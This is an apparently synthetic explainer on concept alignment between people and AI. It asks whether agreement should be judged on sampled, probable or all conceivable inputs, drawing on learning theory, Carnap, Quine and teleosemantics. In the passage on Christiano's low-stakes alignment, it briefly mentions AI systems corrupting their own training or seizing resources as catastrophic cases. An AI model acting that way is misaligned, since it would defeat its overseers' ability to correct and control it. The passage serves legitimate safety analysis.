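# Should concept agreement between humans and AI be judged on actual or possible inputs?

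## What is compared, and on which inputs

Concept alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to classify things using the same concepts as its users. Checking whether the concepts match requires deciding which inputs count. A model may agree with people on every input it has received so far and still disagree with them on one it has not received. Whether that disagreement means the model has a different concept is disputed.

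Suppose a company fits cars with cameras that photograph country roads, and uses a model to mark every picture with a cow in it. A person's concept of a cow, *h*, applies only to cows, while the model's concept, *f*, also applies to life-size statues of cows. In the long run, 1 in every 1,000 pictures contains such a statue. The model has processed 500 pictures so far, none with a statue, and a person would have marked the same pictures as the model. Does the model have the person's concept of a cow?

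### Why shared concepts matter

The question matters in practice because people direct AI systems with words, and a system acts on whatever those words pick out for it. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems need shared concepts before anyone can try to give them shared values. Two of their cases involve systems that had attached ordinary English labels to the wrong things. An image classifier had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk, a situation for which, on their account, its software had no concept.

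Those cases come from much weaker systems than today's, but current systems show a milder version of the problem. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) gives the example of a request to make a poster more appealing "for a five-year-old". The person wants bold shapes and less text, while the AI agent produces bright colours and cartoons. Neither reading is wrong, and the person has to guess which part of the idea the system took differently. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a general reason to expect this. A person teaching a word passes on a small seed, such as a few examples or a translation, rather than a full list of what the word covers, and relies on the learner to extend it in the intended way. The two can therefore agree on the seed and still extend it differently.

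In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) studied how much one such difference can distort conclusions about a person's preferences. They used inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program infers what someone wants by watching what they do. Standard versions assume that the person plans with a correct understanding of their surroundings. The researchers built mazes out of blocks that contained "notches", light blue squares that a walker could pass through. One simulated walker preferred a pink goal to a yellow one but believed every block was solid, so it could reach the pink goal in only one of three mazes and settled for yellow in the other two.

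The standard program confidently inferred that this walker preferred yellow. A program that also estimated whether the walker knew about notches got the preference right, as did 70 of 100 human participants (98 or 99 in each of the other three scenarios). The setting is artificially simple, and the researchers had built the one feature a walker might overlook into the better program. Still, the walker and the standard program differed on whether a handful of squares were obstacles, and that was enough to reverse the inferred preference.

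### A concept as a function

To compare *f* with *h*, we need to put them in a common form. In *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, a technical note on machine learning, Turney takes a concept to be any function from inputs to classes. In the example, an input *x* is a picture, and *f*(*x*) and *h*(*x*) each equal 1 for "cow" and 0 for "no cow". The concepts disagree on *x* when *f*(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*). An advantage of this form is that it doesn't depend on how the rule is written down or stored. As Turney points out, two decision trees can look very different and still be logically equivalent. Using functions also lets us compare a decision tree with a neural network, or either with a person.

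The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on concepts distinguishes how someone sorts things from what their concept correctly refers to. Someone who mistakes a statue for a cow at dusk is wrong about the statue, but their concept of a cow hasn't changed. So *h*(*x*) stands for the person's considered answer when they have a clear view. The pictures must also be sharp enough to distinguish a cow from a statue, since no function of pictures can separate them if both produce the same picture.

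Even with these stipulations, a yes-or-no function is a thin description of a human concept. People treat some members of a category as better examples than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the standard illustration: people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, and are quicker to classify them as fruit. A function that returns 1 for both loses this. (One could let it return a number between 0 and 1, at the price of having to say how close two numbers must be.)

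People also reason with their concepts. A driver who thinks the shape ahead is a cow expects it to move, and perhaps expects a farmer nearby. Some philosophers think a concept is an ability. On their view, having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. A function from pictures to labels captures only the first of these abilities.

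The functional form also leaves out context. Subramonyam and colleagues draw on research that describes people as constructing a concept anew for each task, so the same word brings different features to mind on different occasions. The functional form can account for some of this variation if the input includes the situation as well as the picture, but the set of inputs then becomes much larger, which leaves much more room for disagreement. These omissions matter little in the cow example, because *f* and *h* already give different yes-or-no answers.

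### Three sets of inputs

People use "actual" and "possible" for at least three sets of inputs, which the theory of machine learning distinguishes. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces them through a newcomer to an island who wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will be tasty. The newcomer has tasted a finite sample of papayas. The sample comes from a probability distribution, which determines how likely the newcomer is to come across each kind. The domain is the set of all papayas that one might want to label. The newcomer sees only the sample and does not know the distribution.

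In the cow example, *f* and *h* agree on all 500 pictures, which are the inputs that have occurred. This agreement is weak reassurance, because if each picture independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a statue, the chance that none of the 500 shows one is 0.999 to the power 500, or about 61 percent.

The next set contains every input that has some chance of occurring, however small. The input distribution, *P*, is how probable each input is in the setting where the model works, and this set is called the support of *P*. It includes pictures of statues, although the model has received none.

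The widest set contains every input that anyone could describe. It includes a cow statue on the seabed, which has zero probability of appearing in this company's pictures because no camera on a car will photograph it. Which inputs belong in the set depends on what "possible" means. Perry, in *Semantics, Possible-Worlds*, distinguishes what the laws of physics allow from what is possible in a broader, metaphysical sense. A mechanical cow covered in real hide is physically possible, while an animal that looks like a cow and breaks the law of gravity is possible only in the broader sense.

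A claim that a model agrees with people "on actual inputs" can therefore refer to the 500 pictures or to the whole stream they came from, and "possible inputs" can refer to that stream or to anything that can be described. The statue is a possible input in both senses, but it is an actual input only if "actual inputs" means the whole stream.

### Extension and intension

Philosophers use an older pair of terms, extension and intension, for a related distinction. A word's extension is the set of things it actually applies to. Its intension, in the sense that matters here, is what it would apply to in each possible case. The usual illustration is a story in the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition). Plato had defined man as a featherless, two-footed animal. Diogenes of Sinope plucked a fowl, brought it into the lecture room and said, "Here is Plato's man."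 Plato's school then added "having broad nails" to the definition.

The repair excluded the plucked chicken, but it did not show that the new definition would work for other unusual animals. Perry credits Bertrand Russell with the variant "featherless biped that is not a plucked chicken". This phrase and "human" might apply to exactly the same things in the actual world. They still differ in intension, because a plucked turkey would fit the phrase without being human.

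The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made the distinction exact in *Meaning and Necessity*. He held that two predicates have the same extension if they hold for the same individuals, and the same intension only if this follows from the semantic rules of the language, without appeal to facts. David Lewis later described such intensions as "extension-determining functions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*). Given a possible state of the world, the function returns the things to which the word applies there. Similarly, *f* and *h* each return an answer for any picture, including pictures that no car will ever take. Only *P* depends on what actually stands beside country roads.

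The cow example shows that the distinction between actual and possible inputs doesn't match the one between extension and intension. An extension includes existing things whether or not anybody has seen them. Cow statues exist, so *f* and *h* already differ in extension, even though they have agreed on every picture so far. Strictly speaking, the same is true of the fowl example, because Greek cooks had plucked plenty of birds before Diogenes brought one into a lecture room. The philosophical distinction is between what exists and what could exist. Disputes about AI systems are more often about the difference between the inputs a system will probably receive and those it could receive, and for those disputes we need *P*.

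### Two criteria for a match

The distribution-weighted criterion counts two concepts as matching if the probability of meeting an input on which they disagree is low enough:

*P*(*f* ≠ *h*) ≤ *ε*

Here *P*(*f* ≠ *h*) is the probability that *f*(*x*) and *h*(*x*) differ on an input *x* drawn from *P*, and *ε* is a tolerance fixed beforehand. The formula adapts the usual measure of error in machine learning. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define the error of a prediction rule as the probability that it mislabels a randomly drawn input, and the formula uses the person's concept as the correct labelling. Turney also measures agreement as the probability that two concepts give the same answer, but uses a distribution chosen for the purpose.

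In the example, the only disagreements are over statues, so *P*(*f* ≠ *h*) = 0.001. The model passes with a tolerance of 1 percent and fails with a tolerance of 0.01 percent. A low error rate over all pictures can also hide a higher rate among the pictures the model marks. Suppose cows appear in 10 of every 1,000 pictures, never together with a statue. The model then marks 11 pictures per 1,000, and one of those 11 shows a statue. Its error rate is 0.1 percent over all pictures but about 9 percent over the pictures it marks, which may be the only ones anybody looks at.

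The support-wide criterion has no tolerance. Two concepts match only if

*f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*

where *S* is a stated set of possible inputs. One disagreement anywhere in *S* is enough for a failure, however rare the input. Let *S* be the support of *P*, and the model fails, because *S* contains pictures of statues. It fails again if *S* contains everything describable. If *S* were only the 500 pictures already taken, the model would pass, but then *S* would contain no untested possibilities at all. A verdict under this criterion means little until somebody has said what *S* is.

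The distribution-weighted and support-wide criteria are equivalent when *ε* = 0 and *S* is the support of *P*. A digital picture of fixed size can take only finitely many forms, so every input in the support has a probability above zero. The total probability of disagreement is therefore zero exactly when there is no disagreement in *S*. The criteria can differ if *ε* is above zero or if *S* includes inputs that have zero probability under *P*.

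A worst-case measure of this sort already appears in the work on mazes. Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on how much worse a program can do if it ignores the person's mistaken picture of the surroundings. The limit depends on the largest gap, at any single position and move, between what would happen and what the person expects to happen, regardless of how often the person reaches that position. A large gap at a position the person never reaches can therefore raise the limit, even though it may do no harm.

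### Four positions

There are four main ways to judge whether the model has the person's concept of a cow. The first weights inputs by how often they occur, and the model passes if 1 percent disagreement is tolerated. The second counts every possible input, so the model fails if it and the person disagree about even one statue. The third requires disagreement to stay low in each of a range of conditions named in advance, perhaps including districts with many more statues, because the mix of inputs can change after testing. The fourth compares what the model computes internally with the concept people use, since two rules could give the same answer to every input but reach it in different ways.

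## The case for counting inputs by how often they occur

Machine learning already weights inputs by how often they occur, because the available evidence can support that kind of judgment. Someone who has checked a model's answers on a sample of pictures can estimate how often it will disagree with people on similar pictures, but generally can't show from the sample that it will never disagree.

### What a sample can establish

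The standard account of this goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which introduced what computer scientists now call probably approximately correct learning. A learner receives examples of a concept drawn from an unknown distribution, which can take any form. It has to produce a rule that agrees with the teacher's rule on nearly all inputs, where "nearly all" is measured by the same distribution that supplied the examples.

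The modern form of the guarantee includes a risk *δ* as well as the tolerance *ε*, both chosen beforehand. Given enough examples, the learner returns, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, a rule *f* that meets the distribution-weighted criterion. "Approximately" refers to *ε*, and "probably" refers to *δ*, which allows for an unlucky sample. *Learnability* (2024), a set of course notes, compares such a sample to getting ten heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. The guarantee has to hold for every distribution *P* and every concept *h* in the class the learner is supposed to handle.

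Valiant uses an urn to explain why weighting by frequency makes such a guarantee possible. Someone draws marbles at random from a very large urn to find out what kinds it contains. If every marble is different, a small sample reveals little. But suppose there are only *S* kinds. Valiant proves that after 2*n*(*S* + ln *n*) draws, the probability is more than 1 − 1/*n* that the kinds not yet drawn make up less than 1/*n* of the marbles. With ten kinds and *n* = 100, about 2,900 draws are enough, however common or rare each kind is.

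The result limits the share of marbles whose kinds are missing from the sample, but not the number of missing kinds. If nine of the ten kinds together make up one marble in a million, the sample will almost certainly miss all nine, and the guarantee will still hold.

The same reasoning applies to the 500 pictures if they are independent draws from *P* and the model did not train on them. A model that disagreed with the person on more than 0.6 percent of pictures would have had less than a 5 percent chance of agreeing on all 500. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the disagreement rate is below 0.6 percent, which satisfies a tolerance of 1 percent, but it has learned nothing about statues in particular.

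Valiant's original definition was stricter about false positives. The learned rule could miss positive examples if their total probability was small, but it could never answer yes to any input where the teacher would answer no. The cow model fails that test because it answers yes to statues. Valiant included the requirement only because the classes of concepts in the paper could meet it, and also described a version that weights both kinds of error by probability. That second version corresponds to *P*(*f* ≠ *h*).

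All of this depends on future inputs coming from the same distribution as the examples, and inputs often change after deployment. The figure of 0.6 percent holds for the roads the company has been photographing. It no longer applies if the company sends its cars to a district where every farm shop keeps a fibreglass cow by the gate.

Valiant also imagines a world of robots and elephants, in which one robot has worked out how to recognise elephants and can teach the others by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears. The robots then need to agree on the overwhelming majority of natural inputs, meaning those that occur in their world. "Their behavior on unnatural inputs is irrelevant," Valiant writes. He draws the philosophical conclusion that thought experiments about unnatural situations may be meaningless.

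That claim goes further than the mathematics. The theorem is about what examples can guarantee. Examples of elephants guarantee nothing about mammoths, but it doesn't follow that there is nothing to get right or wrong about mammoths. Each robot would still give some answer if it saw one, and two robots that had always agreed might give different answers.

### Disagreements that never arise

The practical argument for weighting inputs by frequency doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. The model and the person may disagree about a cow statue on the seabed, but if no camera ever photographs it, the disagreement harms nobody. Working to remove that disagreement leaves less effort for the ones that do occur.

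Engineers routinely weigh errors by how often they occur. Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) describes the coin tester in an American vending machine, which accepts quarters and also certain worthless slugs. The machine's owners are wise to keep this cheap tester while slugs are rare, because "it is not cost-effective to protect oneself against negligible abuses", but they would pay for a better one if slugs became common. Better testers would also invite better counterfeits, and no tester, however expensive, gives the right answer for every possible coin.

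Whether an abuse is negligible depends on what it costs as well as how often it happens. A more careful version of the criterion therefore weights each disagreement by both:

expected cost = the sum of *P*(*x*) × *c*(*x*) over all inputs *x* where *f*(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*)

where *c*(*x*) is the cost of a disagreement on *x*. Suppose one model makes an error on 1 input in 1,000, at a cost of 1 each time. Its expected cost is 0.001 per input. Another model makes an error on 1 input in 1,000,000, at a cost of 1,000,000. Its expected cost is 1 per input, a thousand times as much. Yet the plain criterion, *P*(*f* ≠ *h*), prefers the second model, because it disagrees with people a thousand times less often.

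Weighting errors by severity puts the two models in the right order, but it makes the evidence much harder to get. A test of 1,000 random inputs would miss the one-in-a-million error 99.9 percent of the time. To show that an error with a severity of 1,000,000 adds no more than 0.001 to the average severity per input, a tester would have to show that it happens less than once in a billion inputs. That takes about 3 billion test inputs without a failure, at 95 percent confidence. The distribution-weighted criterion then loses its main advantage, which is that a sample of practical size can establish it.

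If no single disagreement can cause a loss greater than *C*, and disagreements occur on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs, then the expected loss per input is at most *εC*. A sample that limits *ε* therefore also limits the expected loss.

### Low stakes and high stakes

*Low stakes alignment* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is about situations with a ceiling of this kind. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and so care only about the system's average behavior over a long period. That period must be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain.

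Suppose the company's customers only want a rough count of cows. The first statue mistaken for a cow makes the count too high by one. Somebody notices and marks the picture as "no cow", and after enough such corrections a retrained model stops making the mistake, without anyone having had to think of statues in advance.

Retraining also loosens the requirement in Valiant's guarantee that the input distribution stay the same. When the distribution changes in a low-stakes setting, the model does badly on the new inputs until it learns from them. The total damage in the meantime is small because each mistake is small.

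Christiano makes this exact. Let *T* be the number of decisions the system makes, and *ρ* the most that any one decision can cost. Let *k* be the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from a given one. The goal is for the system's regret, here its total shortfall compared with a system that acts as people want, to grow no faster than

*ρk*√*T*

The average shortfall per decision is then proportional to *ρk*/√*T*, which shrinks as decisions accumulate. With *ρ* = 1 and *k* = 100, and ignoring constant factors, the limit after 10,000 decisions is an average shortfall of 1, which is the worst possible result, so the limit rules nothing out. After 100 million decisions, the limit is 0.01. But if a single decision can destroy most of what is at stake, *ρ* is so large that the limit rules nothing out for any realistic *T*.

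Mathematicians can prove a limit of this form for convex problems, roughly those where the error surface is shaped like a bowl. Neural networks' error surfaces don't have that shape, so Christiano relies on a less formal argument that something similar should hold for them. The derivation also assumes that somebody can score every decision correctly, which is easy for statues but may be impossible for decisions that people can't follow. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces", none of them a disaster by itself. A further complication is that a system's own choices can affect which inputs it receives next.

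In high-stakes settings, a single mistake does lasting harm before anyone can retrain the system. The Uber car, for example, killed a pedestrian who was crossing in an unusual place. Good average performance on ordinary roads didn't prevent that death, and any later correction came too late. The low-stakes assumption excludes such cases, including any in which AI systems could quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources. Christiano treats preventing catastrophes as the other part of the alignment problem and admits he doesn't quite know how to formulate it.

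The same *f* and *h* could therefore match for the purpose of counting cows but not for steering a car. That is strange if a concept is something that a model or a person simply has. A defender of the criterion can reply that any match is a match for some purpose. Dennett's coin tester gives this reply some support. In Panama, the same device accepts quarter-balboas, which American mints struck from the same stock as quarters. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it to detect quarter-balboas, then accepting one is now correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the device has changed.

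### The frog and the fly

Dennett thinks that human minds work the same way, and that what a mental state means depends on what it is for. Philosophers often use the example of a frog to explain how circumstances could settle what a mental state means. The frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and in its pond all of those are flies. Does the brain state that triggers the snap represent a fly, or a small, dark, moving thing? The two answers differ over a pellet, which the frog would snap at, although no pellet has ever come near the pond.

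Let *P* be the distribution of inputs in the pond. The probability that "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing" disagree is then zero, so they match under the distribution-weighted criterion. They match even under the support-wide criterion, unless somebody adds pellets to the set of possible inputs.

Many philosophers don't accept that a state represents whatever triggers it, because then it could never be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1984, as the "disjunction problem". When a fox in poor light triggers someone's thought of a dog, why is this a mistaken thought about a dog rather than a correct thought about a dog-or-fox? The same question arises for the frog, with flies and flies-or-pellets. Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on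 Teleosemantics*, describes misrepresentation as a central problem for teleosemantics, the family of theories on which the content of an inner state depends on its function.

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, holds that structures in a creature's brain develop during learning to carry a certain kind of information, and that this information is their content. In a later version of the theory, as summarised by the philosopher Stephen Stich, conditioning connects an inner structure to a movement because the structure indicates some condition, and indicating that condition then becomes its function. So if a frog learned to snap in a pond full of flies, the state that makes it snap represents flies, and if a pellet later triggers that state, the frog has mistaken the pellet for a fly.

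Millikan appeals to the history that explains why the mechanism exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), her theory looks at the system that uses the state, which here is the machinery that catches prey. The state represents whatever had to be present on the past occasions when using it helped frogs survive and so kept that machinery in existence. That was frog food, so a frog that responds to a pellet is making a mistake, even if it meets more pellets than flies.

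In Millikan's theory, the occasions that matter are the successful ones that explain why a mechanism persisted, and these may be rare. Most sperm never meet an egg, for example, but their function is still to fertilise eggs. So the theory doesn't quite count inputs by frequency, and in that respect it resembles the cost-weighted criterion more than the plain one.

Fodor objects to Dretske that the frog would have snapped at a pellet if one had drifted past during the learning period. The frog's state would then have developed in response to both flies and pellets. Only luck kept pellets away, and a frog that never met a pellet during learning has the same dispositions as one that did. It is hard to see why that luck should give the two frogs different concepts.

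Fodor's *Against Darwinism* applies the same argument to evolution. If all the dark dots in the pond are flies, a process that selects frogs that catch dots also selects frogs that catch flies. Saying that it selected them *for* catching flies makes a claim about other ponds, where most of the dots are pellets and a frog that snaps at dots goes hungry. A human breeder's intentions can make such a claim true. In Fodor's example, a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell is selecting for price, even if the flowers that sell best also have the biggest roots, because price is what she has in mind. Evolution has no intentions that could make the claim about frogs true. Fodor also doubts that there are general laws about which traits win, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on the surroundings.

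In a footnote to the same paper, Fodor concludes that probabilities can't separate the two descriptions. If two traits always occur together, the probability that one helps is the same as the probability that the other does. Likewise, the distribution-weighted criterion can't separate two concepts that agree on every input in the support of *P*.

Dretske has a partial reply, because the theory considered possible cases from the start. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if both are at 72°F, because it would give the same reading if only the room next door were colder. Similarly, a brain state can depend on a ball's being round without depending on its being plastic, even if every round thing nearby happens to be plastic. Considering possible cases therefore separates properties that go together only by accident. But it doesn't show that the frog's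 state represents flies, because that state depends on something's being small, dark and moving, and would occur without any fly. Slater concludes in *Naturalizing Semantics*, a 1990 dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, that the appeal to learning fails to secure the possibility of misrepresentation.

Millikan can answer that frogs survived because what they swallowed was nourishing, and that its colour didn't contribute to the nourishment. But Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, draws a different conclusion from the same history. She argues that the frog's eyes and brain never responded to nourishment as such, so evolution can't have selected them for doing so. They responded to something small, dark and moving, and on Neander's account a frog that responds to a pellet fitting that description makes no mistake. Both theories give the frog a definite concept, but they differ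 on whether the part of the system that produces the state or the part that uses it determines what that concept is. A list of what the frogs swallowed wouldn't settle that question.

Some writers think there is nothing to settle. *Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini on natural selection*, a reply to a later version of Fodor's argument, treats the ambiguity as a fact about human descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia also lists Dennett among those who see no problem with the frog's state having no single exact content. This is probably the most natural position for someone who counts inputs by frequency. In the pond as it is, the two descriptions apply to the same things, so the question about pellets need not be answered unless pellets appear there.

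### Inputs that did not occur

Fodor's objection raises doubt about whether anyone can judge concepts by actual inputs alone. The narrowest such test compares *f* and *h* only on the pictures already taken. A program that stored the right answers to those 500 pictures and marked every other picture "cow" would then match the person's concept perfectly. Anyone who objects to that verdict is already considering pictures that haven't been taken.

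Using *P* brings in pictures that nobody has taken. The statement that 1 picture in 1,000 contains a statue can't be a summary of the first 500, because none of them did. Reading it as a claim about all the pictures the company will ever take would limit it to actual inputs, but whether the model matches the person's concept could then depend on how long the company survives. If the company goes bankrupt after the 500th picture, the frequency of statues is zero, and the model matches under any tolerance. Had the company survived, the same model would have failed a tolerance of 0.01 percent. If bankruptcy shouldn't affect the match, a defender has to say how often statues *would* have appeared.

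The other versions of the view also depend on what could have happened but didn't. The "probably" in Valiant's guarantee refers to all the samples a learner might have drawn. Christiano measures the stakes of a decision by comparing the results of the different answers a system could give, though it gives only one. Dretske's thermometer carries information because it would have given a different reading in a colder room.

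Millikan's theory comes closest to avoiding hypothetical cases, since it refers to meals that frogs really ate. But it also refers to what explains the frogs' survival, which is harder to determine from the historical record. *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* argues that a biologist who wants to know which of two correlated traits made the difference has to run further experiments. For the frog, that would mean putting pellets in a pond. Bence Nanay's version of teleosemantics drops the history and defines a trait's function by what *would* contribute to the creature's fitness.

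Counting by frequency therefore still requires claims about inputs that never occurred, though fairly modest ones. The 501st picture would have come from the same cameras on the same roads, so the first 500 are good evidence of what it would have looked like. They aren't evidence about the seabed, but counting by frequency doesn't require evidence about places the cameras never go.

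## The case for counting every possible input

Some people think we can learn something about the frog's concept from its readiness to snap at a pellet, even if no pellet ever falls into the pond. On their view, sharing a concept means agreeing on what it *would* apply to. They argue that how often a case comes up depends on the environment, such as the pond or the country road, and that moving to a different environment doesn't change a concept.

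In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) contrasts the phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". Perhaps every creature with one organ also has the other, so the phrases have the same extension. They still differ in meaning, because we can easily describe a creature with a heart and no kidney. As in the frog's pond, the distribution-weighted criterion can't separate the two concepts, but the support-wide criterion can if the set *S* of possible inputs includes creatures that don't exist.

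### Asking about unicorns

Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, proposed a way to test for such differences. Two linguists study the German of one speaker, Karl, by pointing at things and asking whether a word applies to them. One translates *Pferd* as "horse", and the other translates it as "horse or unicorn". There are no unicorns, so nothing Karl says about any actual thing can favour either translation. Carnap's solution is to describe something like a horse with a single horn in the middle of its forehead, or show Karl a picture of one, and ask whether he would call it a *Pferd*. If he says no, that supports the first translation.

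The same method separates *Einhorn* (unicorn) from *Kobold* (goblin). Neither word applies to anything, so a dictionary that swapped their translations would still get every extension right. Carnap doubted that any linguist would accept such a dictionary.

The linguist may ask about any case that someone can describe without contradiction, including cases that break the laws of nature. That makes *S* very large, and Karl won't have an answer for every case in it. He knows which living animals are human, but he would hesitate over a creature halfway between a man and a lion, because he has never had a reason to decide. Carnap concludes that Karl doesn't completely understand his own word. Carnap therefore gives an intension two conditions, one that a thing must meet for Karl to say yes and another that it must meet for him to say no. Things that meet neither condition fall in a zone of vagueness,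 and it would take experiments to find out how large that zone is for real people.

Carnap then imagined a robot that can see objects, read descriptions on punched cards, and answer yes, no or neither when asked whether a word applies. An investigator could question the robot, as with Karl, or work out its answers from its blueprint, just as an engineer can find a car's acceleration by driving it or by studying the engine. Nobody can show the robot a unicorn, but an investigator with the blueprint can calculate what it would answer if shown one, and the result is the same whether or not unicorns exist. Carnap considered the blueprint method more powerful because it can give a general result instead of testing one case at a time.

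The method even extends to physically impossible cases, such as iron that is liquid at 60°F. The investigator can't consistently suppose that the robot sees such iron, because the investigator relies on the law that iron is solid at that temperature to be sure that the robot's own iron cogwheels won't melt. But the investigator can consistently suppose that the robot reads a card describing such iron, and can then calculate whether a given word would apply.

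### Is there anything to be right about?

Carnap was replying to Quine's *Meaning in Linguistics*. Quine argued, in a line Carnap quotes, that until somebody defines sameness of meaning there is "nothing for the lexicographer to be right or wrong about". He contrasted this with inferring the rest of Hercules from his foot, where the inference may be mistaken but there is a real body to compare it with.

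The same essay raises a more general doubt about the word "could". A grammarian wants to describe every utterance that speakers of a language could produce without sounding bizarre. There are infinitely many of these, but people will only ever observe, or even produce, a finite number. Quine suggests that claims about what could happen rest on what does happen, extended by the simplest laws that describe it. If so, when two rules are equally simple and both fit every picture the company's cameras will ever take, there might be no further fact about which of them is the person's concept.

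Carnap answers that a dictionary entry is a hypothesis about how Karl is disposed to speak, and that the linguist can test it. People can discuss plans they may never carry out and follow fairy tales, so Karl can answer a question about a unicorn. His answer is a real event even though the unicorn is imaginary, and it would contradict one of the two dictionaries. This is a good reply for any case that somebody asks about. For cases nobody asks about, it depends on Karl having a disposition to answer one way or the other.

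In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) accepts dispositions of this kind and compares them to solubility, which a substance can have without ever getting wet. The *stimulus meaning* of a sentence for a speaker consists of all the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it and all those that would prompt dissent, including ones that never happen. Quine's method differs from Carnap's mainly in who judges these cases. Carnap's linguist asks Karl what he would say, while Quine's linguist estimates what a speaker would do from how the speaker responds to things.

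Quine illustrates this with an American coin that has an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. A novice believes that every Indian nickel is a buffalo nickel, and will never see anything to suggest otherwise. If somebody produced a coin with the Indian's head and a different design on the back, the novice might conclude that there are two kinds of Indian nickel, while an expert might decide the coin was a fake. "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" therefore match for the expert but not for the novice, even if both have only handled ordinary coins.

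Quine thought that even complete agreement of this kind wouldn't settle what a word refers to. Suppose speakers of an unknown language say *gavagai* in exactly the situations where an English speaker would say "rabbit". The word might apply to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages of a rabbit's life, since anyone who sees a rabbit also sees these. Asking whether two sightings are of the same gavagai doesn't help unless the linguist has already translated "same". The support-wide criterion compares only answers to inputs, so it would count all these concepts as matching.

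### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a concept, "grue", that agrees with "green" on everything anyone has observed so far. In Goodman's wording, which Chow collects in *Goodman's original definition of grue*, "grue" applies to a thing examined before a certain time *t* if it is green, and to anything else if it is blue. If *t* is still in the future, every green emerald that people have examined is also grue, but an emerald first examined after *t* is grue only if it is blue. Chow stresses that no emerald has to change colour, because the definition depends on when somebody examines it.

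Goodman's puzzle was about prediction. The same observations seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses disagree about emeralds examined after *t*. The puzzle also makes it hard to compare concepts, because a learner whose concept is grue would pass every test of "green" that ends before *t*. We can't dismiss grue just because its definition mentions a time, since someone who started with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green) would have to mention *t* to define "green".

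If the learner will still be in use after *t*, emeralds examined then also belong to the input distribution, so someone who weights inputs by frequency can count them too. But nobody can sample those emeralds before *t*.

### Turney's measure of agreement

A tester who can't wait for such cases can generate them. Turney made this into a measurement because engineers had lost confidence in decision trees, even when the trees predicted accurately. The engineers were using trees that a program had learned from factory data to understand why a manufacturing process sometimes gave a low yield, but different batches of data from the same process produced radically different trees.

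To measure how far two such trees differ, Turney adopts a definition from another researcher, Schaffer. Each input is a list of attributes, or *attribute vector*, *a*. The agreement of two concepts is

agree(*f*₁, *f*₂) = *P*(*f*₁(*a*) = *f*₂(*a*))

where *a* comes from a distribution that the tester chooses, which need not be the one that produced the training data. Turney prefers a uniform distribution, which gives every combination of attributes the same probability. Attributes that always occur together in the training data then vary independently. In the story of the featherless biped, the training data correspond to the philosopher's experience of people, and the plucked chicken comes from the new distribution.

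Quine's two phrases can serve as an example. Let *f*₁ be "has a heart" and *f*₂ be "has a kidney", and suppose 60 percent of the creatures in the training data have both organs and the rest have neither.

| Heart | Kidney | *f*₁ | *f*₂ | Share of training data | Share under uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 60% | 25% |
| yes | no | yes | no | 0% | 25% |
| no | yes | no | yes | 0% | 25% |
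| no | no | no | no | 40% | 25% |

Agreement is 1 on the training data but 0.5 under the uniform distribution, because the concepts differ on two of the four combinations. For the cow model, the attributes are "cow-shaped" and "living". The model's concept requires only the first, and the person's requires both. They differ on one of the four combinations, the statue, which is cow-shaped but not living, so their agreement is 0.75, compared with 0.999 on the road.

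Turney proves a theorem for concepts that are logical formulas over yes-or-no attributes. If every combination of attribute values has a probability above zero, agreement equals 1 exactly when the two formulas are equivalent, that is, when they give the same answer in every row of a table like the one above. The distribution-weighted and support-wide criteria then coincide, with a tolerance of zero and *S* as the set of all combinations. Without the condition on probabilities, the equivalence can fail. In the training data, the two rows that separate hearts from kidneys have zero probability, so agreement is 1 although the formulas aren't equivalent.

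Each new attribute doubles the length of the table, so 30 attributes give about a billion rows. Turney therefore estimates agreement from a random sample of *n* combinations. The estimate has a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√*n*, which is half a percentage point for 10,000 combinations. But as with the company's 500 pictures, a perfect score on the sample wouldn't rule out disagreement elsewhere. If the two concepts agreed on all 10,000 combinations, they could still differ on up to about 320,000 rows of the full table, at 95 percent confidence.

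### Learning from counterexamples

Computer scientists have also studied learners that have to get every input right. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) describes a learner that can ask questions before making one final guess, which must match the target concept everywhere. It can ask about a single input, as Carnap's linguist does, or propose a complete rule and ask whether the rule is correct. If the rule is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample, an input on which the rule fails.

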